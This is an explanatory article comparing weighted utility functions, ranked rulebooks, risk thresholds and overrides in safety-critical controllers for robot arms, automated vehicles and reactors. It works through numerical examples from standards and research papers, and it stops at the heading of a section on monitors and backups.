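# Weighted utilities, written rules and verification in safety-critical control

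## How a controller can choose by weights, by rules, or by both

A controller is the part of a machine that reads the sensors and decides, many times a second, what the machine does next. Controllers in robot arms, cars, aircraft and nuclear reactors all have to choose between actions that serve different aims, since the quickest movement is rarely the gentlest or the safest. A designer can have the controller score each possible action by weighing these aims together, then take the action with the highest score. Or the designer can write explicit rules, such as opening a certain valve when the pressure reaches a set level. Many working systems combine the two. Aircraft collision avoidance allows the fullest comparison of the two approaches, because an optimised system there is the successor to one built from written rules.

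### What makes control safety-critical

NASA's *SWE-205*, a page of the agency's software engineering handbook, applies the term "safety-critical" to anything that could lead to severe injury, major damage or mission failure if it is built or performed badly or left with a fault. Software qualifies if it contributes to a hazard, controls or mitigates one, runs a safety-critical function, limits the damage after a hazardous event, or detects a potentially hazardous state and corrects it. A program that only monitors another program therefore qualifies too.

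The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022), in an overview of its standard IEC 61508, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and functional safety as the part of it that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. In the overview's example of a written rule, a valve must open in 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel rises to 2.6 bar, to keep the vessel from rupturing. The rule requires level 2 reliability on a scale of four and a risk reduction of 150, which means ruptures should be 150 times rarer than without the valve.

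In an optimising controller, an override is a written rule that blocks or replaces the action the optimiser chose. NASA's handbook uses the same word for a human operator's intervention, and requires two independent actions for it to prevent accidental overrides. A safe state is a condition in which the hazards are under control. NASA's *SWE-134* gives "disarmed", "power off" and "standby" as examples, and requires software to respond to abnormal conditions in time to prevent the hazardous event. The safe state depends on the machine. A robot arm can usually stop where it is, but stopping is dangerous for a car in the fast lane of a motorway and impossible for an aircraft in flight.

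A formal proof is a mathematical argument, usually checked by a computer, that a model of the system has a stated property in every case the model covers. Tests only sample those cases. However, the proof holds only for the model, which rests on assumptions. For example, a proof that an arm always stops before reaching a person typically assumes a top speed for the person.

### A robot arm with two sets of weights

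In a weighted design, each action a gets a score for each aim, usually between 0 and 1. The controller multiplies every score by a weight, adds the results and picks the action with the highest total:

U(a) = w₁(c)·s₁(a) + w₂(c)·s₂(a) + w₃(c)·s₃(a) + …

This is a utility function. Engineers call it a cost function when its sign is reversed. Here c is the context. If the weights depend on the context, a component called the context classifier must identify the machine's situation from sensor data.

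*Autonomous Systems* gives two weight profiles for an industrial robot. It is a project page for the Adaptive Utility Agent, a framework proposed by Praneeth Tota of the Illinois Institute of Technology. With nobody near, the weights are 0.40 for safety, 0.50 for throughput and 0.10 for smoothness. With a person in the workspace, they become 0.85, 0.12 and 0.03. Suppose the arm can make its next movement fast or slow, with the following made-up scores.

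| Action | Safety | Throughput | Smoothness | Total, nobody near | Total, person near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.815 | 0.727 |
| Slow | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.695 | 0.889 |

With nobody near, the fast movement's weighted scores are 0.280 for safety, 0.475 for throughput and 0.060 for smoothness, and it wins by 0.815 to 0.695. When a person walks in, the weights change and the slow movement wins by 0.889 to 0.727, although the formula and the unweighted scores stay the same. The arm therefore slows down near people without a written rule that requires it.

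With the smoothness weight fixed at 0.10, shifting weight from throughput to safety makes the arm switch from fast to slow once the safety weight passes 0.56.

The scores matter as much as the weights and also involve judgement. Cetiner, Kisner and colleagues (2015) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory adapted utility theory from economics to nuclear reactor control in *Development of a First-of-a-Kind Deterministic Decision-Making Tool*. They compared four curves for turning a component's temperature into a score. All four give 1 at the normal temperature and 0 at the point where the protection system trips. A temperature at the edge of the region in between, which they call degraded, scores 0.66, 0.45, 0.25 or 0.12, depending on the curve.

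A utility can also adapt to its context while its weights stay fixed. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) describes a utility for vehicles that travel in pairs, in which each term penalises the gap between a measured feature and its preferred value. The preferred values change with the curvature of the path, the distance to the nearest object, the position along the route and whether the vehicle is on the inside or the outside of a bend. The same weights can therefore cover both riding side by side and riding in single file around an obstacle, but the vehicle still has to identify its context correctly.

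### Where the weighted sum can fail

Suppose the arm has a third action, "brisk", which scores 0.88 for safety, 1.00 for throughput and 0.90 for smoothness. With a person near, brisk totals 0.895 and slow totals 0.889, so the arm picks brisk. The two actions are equally smooth, so only safety and throughput affect the choice. Compared with slow, brisk scores 0.07 lower on safety, which lowers the total by 0.0595, and 0.55 higher on throughput, which raises it by 0.066. The arm picks the less safe action even though safety has 85% of the weight, because about seven points of throughput offset each point of safety, and brisk gains nearly eight for each point it loses.

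A higher safety weight would only increase the throughput gain needed to offset a given loss of safety. With weights of 0.87 for safety and 0.10 for throughput, slow beats brisk again, but an equally smooth action that scored 0.90 for safety and 1.00 for throughput would beat slow. Whether this is a fault depends on what the safety score means. If 0.88 is comfortably safe, the extra throughput may justify the lower safety score, which suits a designer who wanted a trade-off. If the minimum acceptable score is 0.90, nothing in the formula represents that limit.

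One way to add the boundary is to let utilities run from 1 down to minus infinity, as Cetiner and colleagues do, so that one badly degraded variable can outweigh all the others, however well they score. An override adds it more directly. Near a person, the controller discards every action with a safety score below 0.90 and uses the formula to choose among the rest. This rules out Brisk before the controller adds up any scores.

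The context classifier is the other weak point. If it misses the person, the arm applies the weights for an empty zone and, with no error in the arithmetic, chooses the fast movement over the slow one by 0.815 to 0.695 while somebody is standing beside it. In a real arm, the safety scores would probably fall as a person came closer. This would give some protection, but only if the scores use a sensor that has detected the person.

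A classifier that reports a probability is of limited help. If the controller blends the two weight profiles in proportion to the probability that someone is there, fast scores higher than slow until that probability reaches about 43%. The scores and weights determine this threshold, which nobody chose as an acceptable risk.

*Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) tested context-dependent weights in predicting when a mobile robot's navigation is about to fail. It compared a predictor with fixed weights on its errors with one whose weights respond to speed, nearby obstacles and poor sensing. The adaptive weights cut the cost of missed events from 313 to 82, but most of that gain came from raising the alarm more readily. At equal false-alarm rates, the adaptive version scored 0.986 for its coverage of high-severity events and the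 fixed version 0.984, and both scored 0.935 on a cost-weighted measure of accuracy. The remaining advantage was mainly in states that looked harmless by distance and sensing but came before serious events. Predicting failures is a different task from choosing actions, so the result carries over loosely at best. Still, it suggests that any claim for adaptive weights should be checked against a fixed but more cautious setting.

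### The case for a single formula

The main attraction of the weighted design is that little has to change when the machine meets a new kind of situation. In Tota's proposal, a cobot (a robot that shares its workspace with people) needs no separate program for collaborative work, and a drone needs no special rule for storms. *Self-Driving & AV Systems*, the companion page on cars, makes the same argument about construction zones and tunnel entrances. Each would need a new weight profile and a signal that lets the classifier detect it, but the decision formula would stay the same.

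Tota adds, in *Appendix C — Real-World Applications*, that with rules somebody has to foresee every conflict between aims and write down how to resolve it. The number of such conflicts grows combinatorially with the number of aims, whereas a weighted sum gains one term per aim. Cetiner and colleagues had earlier made a milder claim about automated driving, that designers can modify and extend a utility function with less effort than a structure of rules.

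Explicit weights are also open to argument. *Foundations of Computational Agents*, a textbook, notes that in public decisions people can dispute a stated utility and test how much the decision depends on it, much as the 0.56 above shows for the arm. A safety score is a measurable stand-in for what designers want, and the textbook warns that an agent which optimises such a stand-in may miss what they wanted.

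These arguments concern design effort, and Tota's figures are illustrative, so they cannot show that the savings are real. The argument about growth looks weaker when contexts overlap. *Autonomous Systems* gives a drone whose battery is below 25% a hazard profile, with weights of 0.80 on safety and 0.05 on energy. The appendix gives a drone whose battery is below 30% a profile with 0.40 on each. A drone at 20% charge fits both, so somebody has to decide which profile applies, or what happens when the battery runs low in a storm. That decision is a rule, wherever it is stored. A new profile also needs testing. Under NASA's practice, software assurance staff confirm that the project has tested the values of any loaded data that affect hazardous behaviour, along with the rules and scripts, and a stored set of weights is loaded data.

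The controller in *Autonomous Systems* ranks actions by a formula, with "no separate rule sets", but it must also pass a gate before it acts. Its confidence and its expected performance must both reach a minimum for the current context, or it goes to a safe state. The illustrative minimum for confidence is 0.70 for an industrial robot in an empty zone, 0.90 with people present and 0.95 for a surgical robot. Below the threshold, a robot near people slows to the collaborative speed limit and stops if it predicts a collision. In the companion page's example, a car makes a controlled stop at the safest place available if no remote operator can help.

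A separate component holds the hard safety rules: speed limits near people, force limits for contact, exclusion zones and emergency-stop conditions. If it flags a proposal from the motion planner and the system cannot resolve the conflict, the system uses the most conservative safe output. The framework leaves hardware interlocks and the plant's conventional safety logic in place.

The gate does not fully protect against the classifier's mistakes, because its thresholds depend on the same context. If the classifier misses a person and the controller's confidence is 0.80, the arm moves, because the threshold for an empty zone is 0.70. With the right context, the threshold would have been 0.90 and the arm would have gone to its safe state. Verifying the gate for every input that drives confidence below the threshold also takes a proof, because tests cannot cover every input, although according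 to the page a test suite is enough. Even a proven gate would leave open whether the confidence figure is reliable.

### The case for written rules

Someone who did not write a rule can read it, test it apart from the other rules and find out who is responsible for it. Testing IEC's valve rule takes a pressure gauge and a stopwatch. Under NASA's handbook, assurance staff confirm that each safety requirement traces back to a hazard and forward to one or more tests. This is hard to do for a safety weight of 0.85, because the number doesn't correspond to a single hazard and its effect depends on all the other weights and scores.

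Robot arms already work under a written rule of some sophistication. Under speed and separation monitoring, as *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* explains, the robot keeps a minimum distance from a person, long enough for it to brake before contact, and updates that distance after every movement by either. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* gives the formula from the technical specification ISO/TS 15066:

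S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here S_h is the distance the person covers before the robot stops, S_r is the distance the robot covers before it reacts, and S_s is its braking distance. C allows for a hand or arm that reaches in before the sensor responds, and the two Z terms allow for errors in locating the person and the robot.

In an invented but plausible example, a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second. The arm moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes in another 0.4. Before the arm stops, the person covers 0.8 metres and the arm 0.3. Adding 0.2 metres for the last three terms gives a required distance of 1.3 metres. At a quarter of the speed and the same rate of braking, the arm needs only about 0.56 metres. So this rule, too, makes the arm fast when people are far away and slow when they are close, contrary to the common picture of adaptable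 weights and rigid rules. Unlike the weighted sum, it never allows a shorter distance in exchange for more throughput.

The rule also has an identifiable author, a technical committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that worked with its European counterpart. The committee's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the current standard for industrial robot applications, incorporates most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 and sets out the separation distance in a binding annex.

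Similar arguments apply to road vehicles. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) uses rulebooks, which are sets of rules ordered by priority. Each rule has its own measure of violation, such as the kinetic energy transferred in a collision. A regulator can specify the rulebook, and the designer can then add a measure of risk to each rule for use in planning. An investigator can trace the vehicle's choice of one path over another to comparisons on particular rules. Engineers can also write requirements in formal specification languages, so that there is an exact statement to prove.

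Rules also cause difficulties because they can conflict. Wongpiromsarn describes a highway with a 65-mile-per-hour limit on which most people drive at 80, so obeying the limit and following the traffic may each raise the risk of an accident. A list of rules without priorities does not specify which the controller should do.

Rules can also be wrong from the start. IEC cites a study by the British safety regulator of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical and petroleum plants and machinery. The primary cause of 44% of the incidents was in the specification, and more than 60% of the failures were built in before the system entered service. The study shows that people can miss what a specification leaves out, even when it is easy to read. However, the sample is small, and it does not show that weights would have done better, since a weight profile is also a specification.

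### Combining the two

In most combinations, the rules determine which actions are permitted and the weights determine which of those the controller chooses. Cetiner and colleagues describe a BMW automated-driving system that computes a utility for each motorway lane from the driver's settings, the vehicle's properties and the surrounding traffic. A rule-based layer then checks that the preferred lane change would break no traffic rule and create no safety problem. BMW tested the system successfully on a public freeway in August 2011, which shows that the arrangement can work in traffic but gives little evidence of how often it would fail.

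A controller can also adapt within a written rule. Plants often run a robot near people at one constant speed, chosen for the worst collision possible at that workplace. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* describes a system that locates people with deep learning and raises the robot's speed to the maximum the specification allows at their current distance. The limit is still a written rule, but the robot's compliance now depends on a learned component finding the person.

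Driving rulebooks commonly rank safety above traffic law and traffic law above comfort, but planners often approximate that strict ranking with a weighted sum because it is quicker to compute (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026, *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*).

The reactor design at Oak Ridge separates weights from rules the most. Its supervisory controller uses weighted utilities to compare ways of recovering from a disturbance. The design requirements bar it from performing any safety function, interfering with a safety system or overriding the operators. If the controller fails to act, an independent protection system brings the plant to an acceptable shutdown state. Cetiner and colleagues considered utility functions that change with plant conditions, but wrote in 2015 that nobody had yet shown that using such functions was stable, reliable and safe.

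## What theory says about weights and ranked rules

The robot arm whose utility function gave safety 85% of the weight still chose a less safe movement near a person to increase throughput. A designer can rule out such trades by ranking the aims, so that throughput counts only between equally safe movements. However, a planner that follows a ranking exactly has to solve one optimisation problem for each level of the ranking and another for performance, many times a second. A weighted sum needs only one each time. Weights that always led to the same choice as the ranking would avoid this extra computation, but whether they exist depends on the options, the form of the penalties and how uncertain the outcomes are.

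### Strict rankings and rulebooks

Under a lexicographic order, the controller compares two options on the most important aim first and moves to the next aim only if they tie. Suppose V₁(x), V₂(x) and so on measure how badly option x violates each aim, from the most important down. Then x beats y if x has the smaller violation at the first level where they differ. The arm's slow movement beats the brisk one at the first level, however much throughput the brisk one offers.

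Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, generalised this order for the self-driving cars of the company nuTonomy. In their rulebooks, each rule r gives an outcome x a violation r(x), which is zero for full compliance, and the priority order may leave some rules tied and others unranked against each other. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y when

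for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), some higher-priority rule r′ has r′(x) < r′(y).

An outcome x is at least as good as y if, for every rule on which x does worse, it does better on a more important one. Censi and colleagues prove that this relation is a preorder, meaning that every outcome is at least as good as itself, and if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Strict preferences therefore never form a cycle, although two outcomes may be incomparable.

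If every rule has its own place in a single ranking, the definition reduces to the lexicographic order. If all the rules have equal rank, no higher-ranked rule can compensate for a violation, so x is at least as good as y only if it violates no rule more than y does. This product order, also called the Pareto order, leaves most trade-offs undecided. Wongpiromsarn treats weighted formulas as the equal-rank case, which is loosely true. The 2019 definitions allow a designer to merge equal-ranked rules into a weighted sum with positive weights, but they also allow other formulas, and the designer must choose the weights because equal rank does not determine them.

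An example from the 2019 paper shows how an incomplete ranking can leave a choice undecided. A car has an obstacle in its lane and four possible paths. Path a stays blocked behind the obstacle, and path b passes close to it within the lane. Paths c and d leave the lane to give the obstacle more room, and d is longer than c. The rulebook ranks getting past the obstacle highest and path length lowest. Lane keeping and clearance fall in between and are not ranked against each other. Under this rulebook, b, c and d are all better than a, and c is better than d, but b is incomparable with c and d. Path b becomes the best if the designer then ranks lane keeping above clearance, and c becomes the best if the designer ranks clearance higher.

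Adding a priority in this way never overturns a preference the rulebook already implied, and neither does merging equal-ranked rules or adding a new rule below all the others. The mathematician Konstantin Slutsky suggests in Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal* that a law could fix the top priorities and leave manufacturers to rank, for example, staying in lane against staying away from the kerb.

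### Why one number cannot hold a strict ranking

The expected utility theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern gives four conditions under which preferences between gambles amount to maximising the expected value of a single number. Preferences must cover every pair of gambles (completeness) and be consistent along a chain (transitivity). They must also stay the same when someone mixes the same third gamble into both options in the same proportion (independence). Finally, if someone ranks gamble p above q and q above r, some mixture of p and r must be exactly as good as q (continuity).

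Suppose one trip takes 10 minutes and carries some risk of a fatal collision, while another takes 20 minutes and carries none. Continuity requires that at some probability of a collision, perhaps one in many billions, the two trips are equally good. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) formalises the opposite view as an axiom called Safety First. Under this axiom, any probability of the unsafe outcome, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe one.

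Safety First violates continuity. A mixture that gives the quick trip with probability α and the collision with probability 1 − α is worse than the slow trip for every α below 1. At α = 1, the mixture is the quick trip itself, which is better than the slow trip. No value of α makes the mixture and the slow trip equally good, as continuity requires.

Hausner showed in 1954 that a decision maker whose preferences violate continuity but meet the other three conditions still maximises expected utility, except that the utility is a list of numbers compared lexicographically. Shakerinava and colleagues show that when there is a single unsafe outcome, the list needs two entries, one for the probability of staying safe and one for the expected utility of the safe outcomes. No formula can combine the two into one number whose expected value orders every gamble correctly.

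This supports Wongpiromsarn's complaint in the Iowa State University article that if safety truly comes first, "you can't capture that with a single weight". But the theorem concerns an order over all possible gambles, while a controller facing one decision only has to get that decision right. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that single-number rewards may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

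### Weights that lead to the same choice

When the list of options is finite, a weighted sum with large enough weights can always reproduce the order given by ranked rules. Suppose a vehicle can choose among several routes, and the rules rank lower collision risk above shorter travel time. Any two routes with different collision risks differ by at least one in a million, and travel times differ by at most 10 minutes. If the cost function counts a collision as more than 10 million minutes, the smallest difference in risk outweighs the largest difference in time, and the weighted sum orders the routes exactly as the rules do. If a new route's risk differs from another's by only one in a hundred million, the weight may have to exceed a billion minutes. When risk can vary continuously, the differences can be arbitrarily small, and no finite weight is certain to order every pair correctly.

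In *Optimization of Rulebooks via Asymptotically Representing Lexicographic Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, Penlington, Zanardi and Frazzoli (2024) build the weights from powers of one parameter, λ. For three rules, the cost is λ³r₀ + λ²r₁ + λr₂, with r₀ the most important. Suppose option x violates only the second rule, by 5, and option y violates only the first, by 0.1. Under the ranked rules, x is better than y. It also has the lower weighted cost when 0.1λ³ exceeds 5λ², which happens when λ is above 50. Each pair of options has such a threshold, so for a finite list of options, any λ above the largest threshold makes the weighted cost order the whole list as the ranked rules do.

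Penlington and colleagues argue that computers have limited numerical precision, so in practice the options are countable and some utility function must represent the ranking. They acknowledge that this does not provide a usable λ. Their algorithms raise λ during the optimisation instead of fixing it in advance.

A controller needs to find only the best option, not the whole order. In August 2026, Hajieghrary and colleagues at Torc Robotics worked out exactly which weights make a controller choose that option when the problem is convex. A problem is convex if a blend of any two possible plans is also possible, and the blend's cost and violations are no higher than the same blend of the two plans' values. They study model predictive control, in which the controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and plans again.

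The exact method is a cascade that minimises the violation at the top level, then the violation at the second level among the plans that achieve the first minimum, and so on. Finally, it minimises the performance cost J among the remaining plans. The weighted method minimises J + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … in a single step.

The theorem can be pictured geometrically. Each plan is a point whose coordinates are its violations and its cost. In a convex problem, these points and all the points worse than at least one of them form a solid without dents. Minimising a weighted sum of the coordinates is like pushing a flat sheet against the solid from the low-cost side, at a tilt set by the weights. The weights reproduce the cascade's choice if and only if the sheet touches the solid at the cascade's point. If the solid has a sharp corner there, a range of weights gives that choice.

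When the penalties and rules are linear, the suitable weights form a region with flat sides. A linear program, a standard and fast kind of optimisation, can test whether given weights lie inside that region. Once the sides are known, a second linear program can find weights near the middle, which leaves a margin for error. According to the paper, Sherali proved in 1982 that suitable weights exist when the whole problem is linear.

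In the paper's first example, the controller chooses two quantities, z₁ and z₂, each between 0 and 10. The top rule is z₁ + z₂ ≤ 8 and the second is z₁ ≤ 3. The cost is J = −2z₁ − z₂, so higher values are better and z₁ is worth twice as much as z₂. The cascade satisfies both rules and then makes z₁ as large as it can. This gives z₁ = 3 and z₂ = 5, with a cost of −11. The weighted method minimises

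−2z₁ − z₂ + w₁·max(0, z₁ + z₂ − 8) + w₂·max(0, z₁ − 3).

Starting from (3, 5), raising z₂ by one unit improves J by 1 and breaks the top rule by 1. This improves the weighted objective unless w₁ is at least 1. Raising z₁ by one unit and lowering z₂ by one unit keeps the sum at 8, improves J by 1 and breaks the second rule by 1. This improves the weighted objective unless w₂ is at least 1. The two conditions are also sufficient, so the region is w₁ ≥ 1 and w₂ ≥ 1. If either weight is exactly 1, the right answer, (3, 5), ties with others, so in practice both weights should be a little higher. If w₁ is only 0.5 and w₂ is 2, the weighted method gives (3, 10), which breaks the top rule by 5.

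Weights of 2 on the top rule and 9 on the second work just as well as 9 and 2, because both rules can hold at once. The order of priority matters when the rules conflict. In an invented example, the controller chooses one quantity z with cost −z, the top rule is z ≤ 3 and the second is z ≥ 5. The cascade chooses 3. Between 3 and 5, each extra unit of z reduces the cost by 1 and the violation of the second rule by 1, but increases the violation of the top rule by 1. For the weighted sum to give 3 as well, the top weight must therefore be at least w₂ + 1, where w₂ is the weight on the second rule.

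In this example, weights of 12 and 10 work as well as 100 and 10, although engineers often make each weight many times larger than the next. The weights must also be large enough relative to the performance weight, which is fixed at 1. In the first example, weights of 2 and 2 work but 0.5 and 0.5 do not, although the ratio is the same. The region of weights that work is specific to one planning problem, so weights that are right at one moment can be wrong at the next.

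### Linear and squared penalties

These exact results depend on penalties that grow in proportion to the violation. Many planners square the violation instead, because gradient-based solvers work well with smooth functions. Suppose that exceeding a limit by a small amount v improves the rest of the objective by m·v, where m is the rule's multiplier, the value of relaxing the limit by one unit. A positive multiplier means that the plan is at the limit and would do better on its other aims by exceeding it.

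With a linear penalty, the controller minimises −m·v + w·v, and the best v is zero as soon as w exceeds m. With a squared penalty, it minimises −m·v + w·v², which is lowest at

v = m / (2w).

If the multiplier is positive, the violation is above zero for every finite weight. The squared penalty is flat at the limit, so a tiny violation adds almost no penalty, while the gain from it is proportional to its size. Doubling the weight only halves the violation. If the multiplier is zero, exceeding the limit brings no gain, so the plan stays within it.

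Hajieghrary and colleagues prove the same result for several levels of rules. When a binding rule has a nonzero multiplier, no finite weight w on its squared violation reproduces the cascade's answer, and the violation shrinks in proportion to 1/w. This rate applies to a solution close to the cascade's answer, and proving that this solution is the best overall takes a further argument. In the first example both multipliers are 1, so squared penalties with weights of 100 would leave each rule violated by 0.005.

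Their second example is a vehicle that starts at position 0 and takes four steps towards a target at 10. The cost is the square of its final distance from the target. In order of priority, its position must not exceed 3 (safety), no step may be longer than 2 (legal) and no step may be shorter than 1.5 (comfort). Under the cascade, the vehicle takes four steps of 0.75 and stops at 3. It breaks the comfort rule at every step and ends with a cost of 49.

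With squared penalties and a comfort weight of 1, the target and the comfort rule both push the vehicle past 3. The target contributes 14 to the multiplier and the comfort rule 1.5, for a total of 15.5. To keep the squared safety violation at or below 0.01, that is, an overshoot of at most 0.1, the paper gives a minimum safety weight of 77.5, which is 15.5 divided by twice 0.1. The paper calls this threshold exact, but solving the example directly gives an overshoot of 15.5/(2w₁ + 2.5) and a threshold of 76.25, so 77.5 is slightly higher than necessary. Cutting the overshoot to 0.01 would take a weight of about 774. A linear penalty on the safety rule would hold the vehicle at exactly 3 with any weight above 15.5.

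The method of Penlington and colleagues has the same difficulty. It needs smooth rules that are flat wherever the vehicle complies, so its solutions approach those of the ranking as λ grows but may not reach them at any finite λ.

A small overshoot may not matter for a comfort rule, and a designer who knows its size can compensate by setting the limit slightly tighter. That is harder on the road, because the overshoot varies with the multiplier, which depends on how much exceeding the limit would serve the other aims at that moment.

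### Options that no weights can reach

Driving problems are often not convex. A car can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but a blend of the two paths runs into it. The equations that describe steering are not convex either, so the planner of Hajieghrary and colleagues replaces them with a linear approximation around the current plan, and the guarantee covers only that approximation. When a problem is not convex, the solid of possible outcomes can have dents, and a flat sheet cannot touch a point inside a dent.

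Suppose a car comes up behind a lorry that has stopped in its lane. The car can wait, pass slowly or pass quickly. The following table gives made-up scores for each option. Its last three columns show the weighted totals for different weights on safety, with the rest of the weight on progress.

| Action | Safety | Progress | Safety weight 0.50 | Safety weight 0.57 | Safety weight 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
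| Wait | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.525 | 0.585 | 0.695 |
| Pass slowly | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.550 | 0.564 | 0.590 |
| Pass quickly | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.625 | 0.587 | 0.515 |

No set of weights makes the car choose to pass slowly. The scores for waiting and passing quickly average 0.65 for safety and 0.50 for progress. This average equals passing slowly's score for safety and exceeds it for progress, so at least one of the two always has a higher weighted score than passing slowly. Letting the weights change with the context therefore does not help. As the safety weight rises, the car switches directly from passing quickly to waiting.

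Yet neither waiting nor passing quickly is better on both safety and progress than passing slowly, and a designer may well want that compromise. A strict ranking does not select it either, because the car waits if safety ranks first and passes quickly if progress ranks first. A rule that requires a safety score of at least 0.60 and then maximises progress does select it, as does a formula that maximises the lower of the two scores.

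### When every action breaks a rule

Another way to keep safety out of the trade-off is to use hard constraints, which the controller may never break, but these fail when they conflict. Suppose someone steps in front of a car that cannot stop in time, and the only way around them leads into an oncoming vehicle. If avoiding the pedestrian and avoiding the other vehicle are both hard constraints, the controller has no permitted action, even though the vehicle must still do something, as Wongpiromsarn points out in the Iowa State University article.

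Ranking the constraints lets a controller choose an action even when it cannot satisfy all of them. In the rulebooks of Censi and colleagues, no outcome is infeasible. Each rule assigns every outcome a degree of violation, and the controller picks the least bad outcome it can reach. This works only if the rules measure how bad a violation is. If the collision rule measures kinetic energy, a car that cannot avoid hitting someone still slows down as much as possible. A rule that recorded only whether a collision happened would give the car no reason to brake once a collision was certain. Similarly, Censi and colleagues recommend measuring how long and by how much a car exceeds a 45 km/h speed limit.

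The ranking itself can be controversial, and writing it down makes disagreements visible but cannot settle them. In one of the paper's examples, a car can either hit an object in its own lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. The rulebook gives avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault priority over avoiding collisions that others cause, so the car stays in its lane and hits the object. A regulator might prefer to rank outcomes by total harm, which would sometimes give a different order.

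This argument favours rankings over hard constraints but not over weights, because a weighted sum also returns an action in every situation. Wongpiromsarn says in the same article that safety should be a hard limit the system never crosses, but no ranking can keep a vehicle within a limit when all its options cross it.

### Tolerances for risk

Uncertainty is a more serious problem for strict rankings. Under Safety First, the controller compares the probabilities of staying safe and considers other aims only if those probabilities are exactly equal, which estimates of real risks hardly ever are. If a parked car is even slightly less likely to be in a collision than a moving one, a strict ranking keeps it parked, however important the journey. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic objectives suit only aims that cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in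 practice.

One possible fix is to treat small differences in risk as ties, but this can produce circular preferences. Suppose three plans have collision risks of 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 in a million, each plan is faster than the one before, and differences below 0.5 count as ties. The second plan beats the first on speed, and the third beats the second on speed. But the first beats the third on safety, so the controller has no best plan.

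Wongpiromsarn avoids this by comparing each risk with a fixed threshold instead of with the other options. Each rule r has a risk measure ρ and a threshold γ, and the violation that counts is the excess

max(ρ − γ, 0).

The risk measure may be the expected violation or the worst case. It may also be the value at risk, which is the level that the violation has a chosen probability of not exceeding, or the conditional value at risk, which is roughly the average violation in the cases beyond that level. Every plan still has one number per rule, so the ranking is still a preorder and preferences cannot be circular. With a threshold of 1.5 in a million, the first two of the three plans above count as equally safe, so the second ranks first because it is faster, and the third ranks last.

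In the paper's worked example, a car travels at 15 metres per second towards a group of pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. The measure of a collision is the square of the speed at impact.

| Action | Probability of collision | Speed at impact, squared | Expected violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0.001 | 225 | 0.225 |
| Slow gently | 0.010 | 175 | 1.75 |
| Brake hard to a stop | 0 | – | 0 |
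| Move over by 1 metre | 0 | – | 0 |

The top rule is to avoid collisions with pedestrians, and lane keeping comes second. Traffic flow and passenger comfort come last, with no ranking between them. Slowing gently has the highest expected violation, because pedestrians who want to cross may think the car is giving way.

With thresholds of zero, braking hard and moving over tie on collisions, and the lane-keeping rule then favours braking. The car would make an emergency stop whenever it approached people walking on the pavement, which illustrates the objection to strict rankings. If the designer accepts a collision probability of up to 0.001, the car holds its speed, which satisfies every rule. If the designer insists on a lower probability but tolerates a deviation of 1 metre from the lane, the car moves over. The car can also slow gently if the designer measures collisions by the worst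 case, sets a threshold between 175 and 225, and allows no deviation from the lane.

Each of the four actions is therefore best under some setting, and Wongpiromsarn concludes that no trajectory is best for everyone. The figures are illustrative. A car that accepted a collision probability of 0.001 at each encounter would hit about one person for every thousand groups it passed.

Setting a threshold thus requires a judgement about how much risk progress is worth, which the strict ranking was meant to avoid. A stated limit on the probability of a collision is easier to debate than a safety weight of 0.85. But among plans below the limit, the collision rule does not favour the safer ones. A plan that slightly exceeds the limit loses to one that meets it, however much progress the riskier plan offers. If no plan meets the limit, the smallest reduction in risk again comes before everything else.

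Thresholds can also make the best policy more complicated. Shakerinava and colleagues compare two kinds of Markov decision process (a model of sequential choice with states, actions, probabilities and rewards). In the first, the rewards are strictly ranked, and under a standard assumption about discounting, one policy without randomness is best from every starting state. In the second, the controller maximises one reward while keeping the expected value of a second quantity within a limit, and the best policy may have to choose at random between actions and may depend on where the system starts. A rulebook that limits an expected violation to a threshold, and ranks performance below meeting that threshold, poses the second kind of problem whenever the threshold is attainable, so it can have the same drawbacks.

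*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) turns the thresholds into a planning method. At each level of the ranking, the algorithm keeps all the policies that meet the threshold and minimises the risk only if none does. If it has to stop early, it still reports a bound on how far its answer may be from the best at each level. The bound is valid only if the designer knows in advance how quickly each risk can change as the policy changes.

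In one test problem, a car merges into a gap on a highway. Avoiding collisions ranks first, followed by not forcing the vehicle behind to brake, keeping a three-second gap, and comfort. The collision rules for the vehicles in front and behind have equal rank, and the method counts only the larger violation, so a comfortable distance from one vehicle cannot make up for being too close to the other. The method combines the two comfort rules, for acceleration and for sharp curves, in a weighted sum, so the weights affect only how it trades one kind of discomfort against the other.

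## What overrides can guarantee

No weighting or ranking can keep a vehicle within a limit once every available action crosses it. An override can guarantee the limit only if it acts while at least one action still leads to safety. Engineers usually put such an override in a separate layer between the optimiser and the motors or brakes. This layer can be far simpler than the optimiser, which makes its properties easier to prove. That simplicity matters most for learned controllers. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that the complexity that makes learned robot policies capable also limits how much confidence anyone can place in them.

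### A monitor, a switch and a backup

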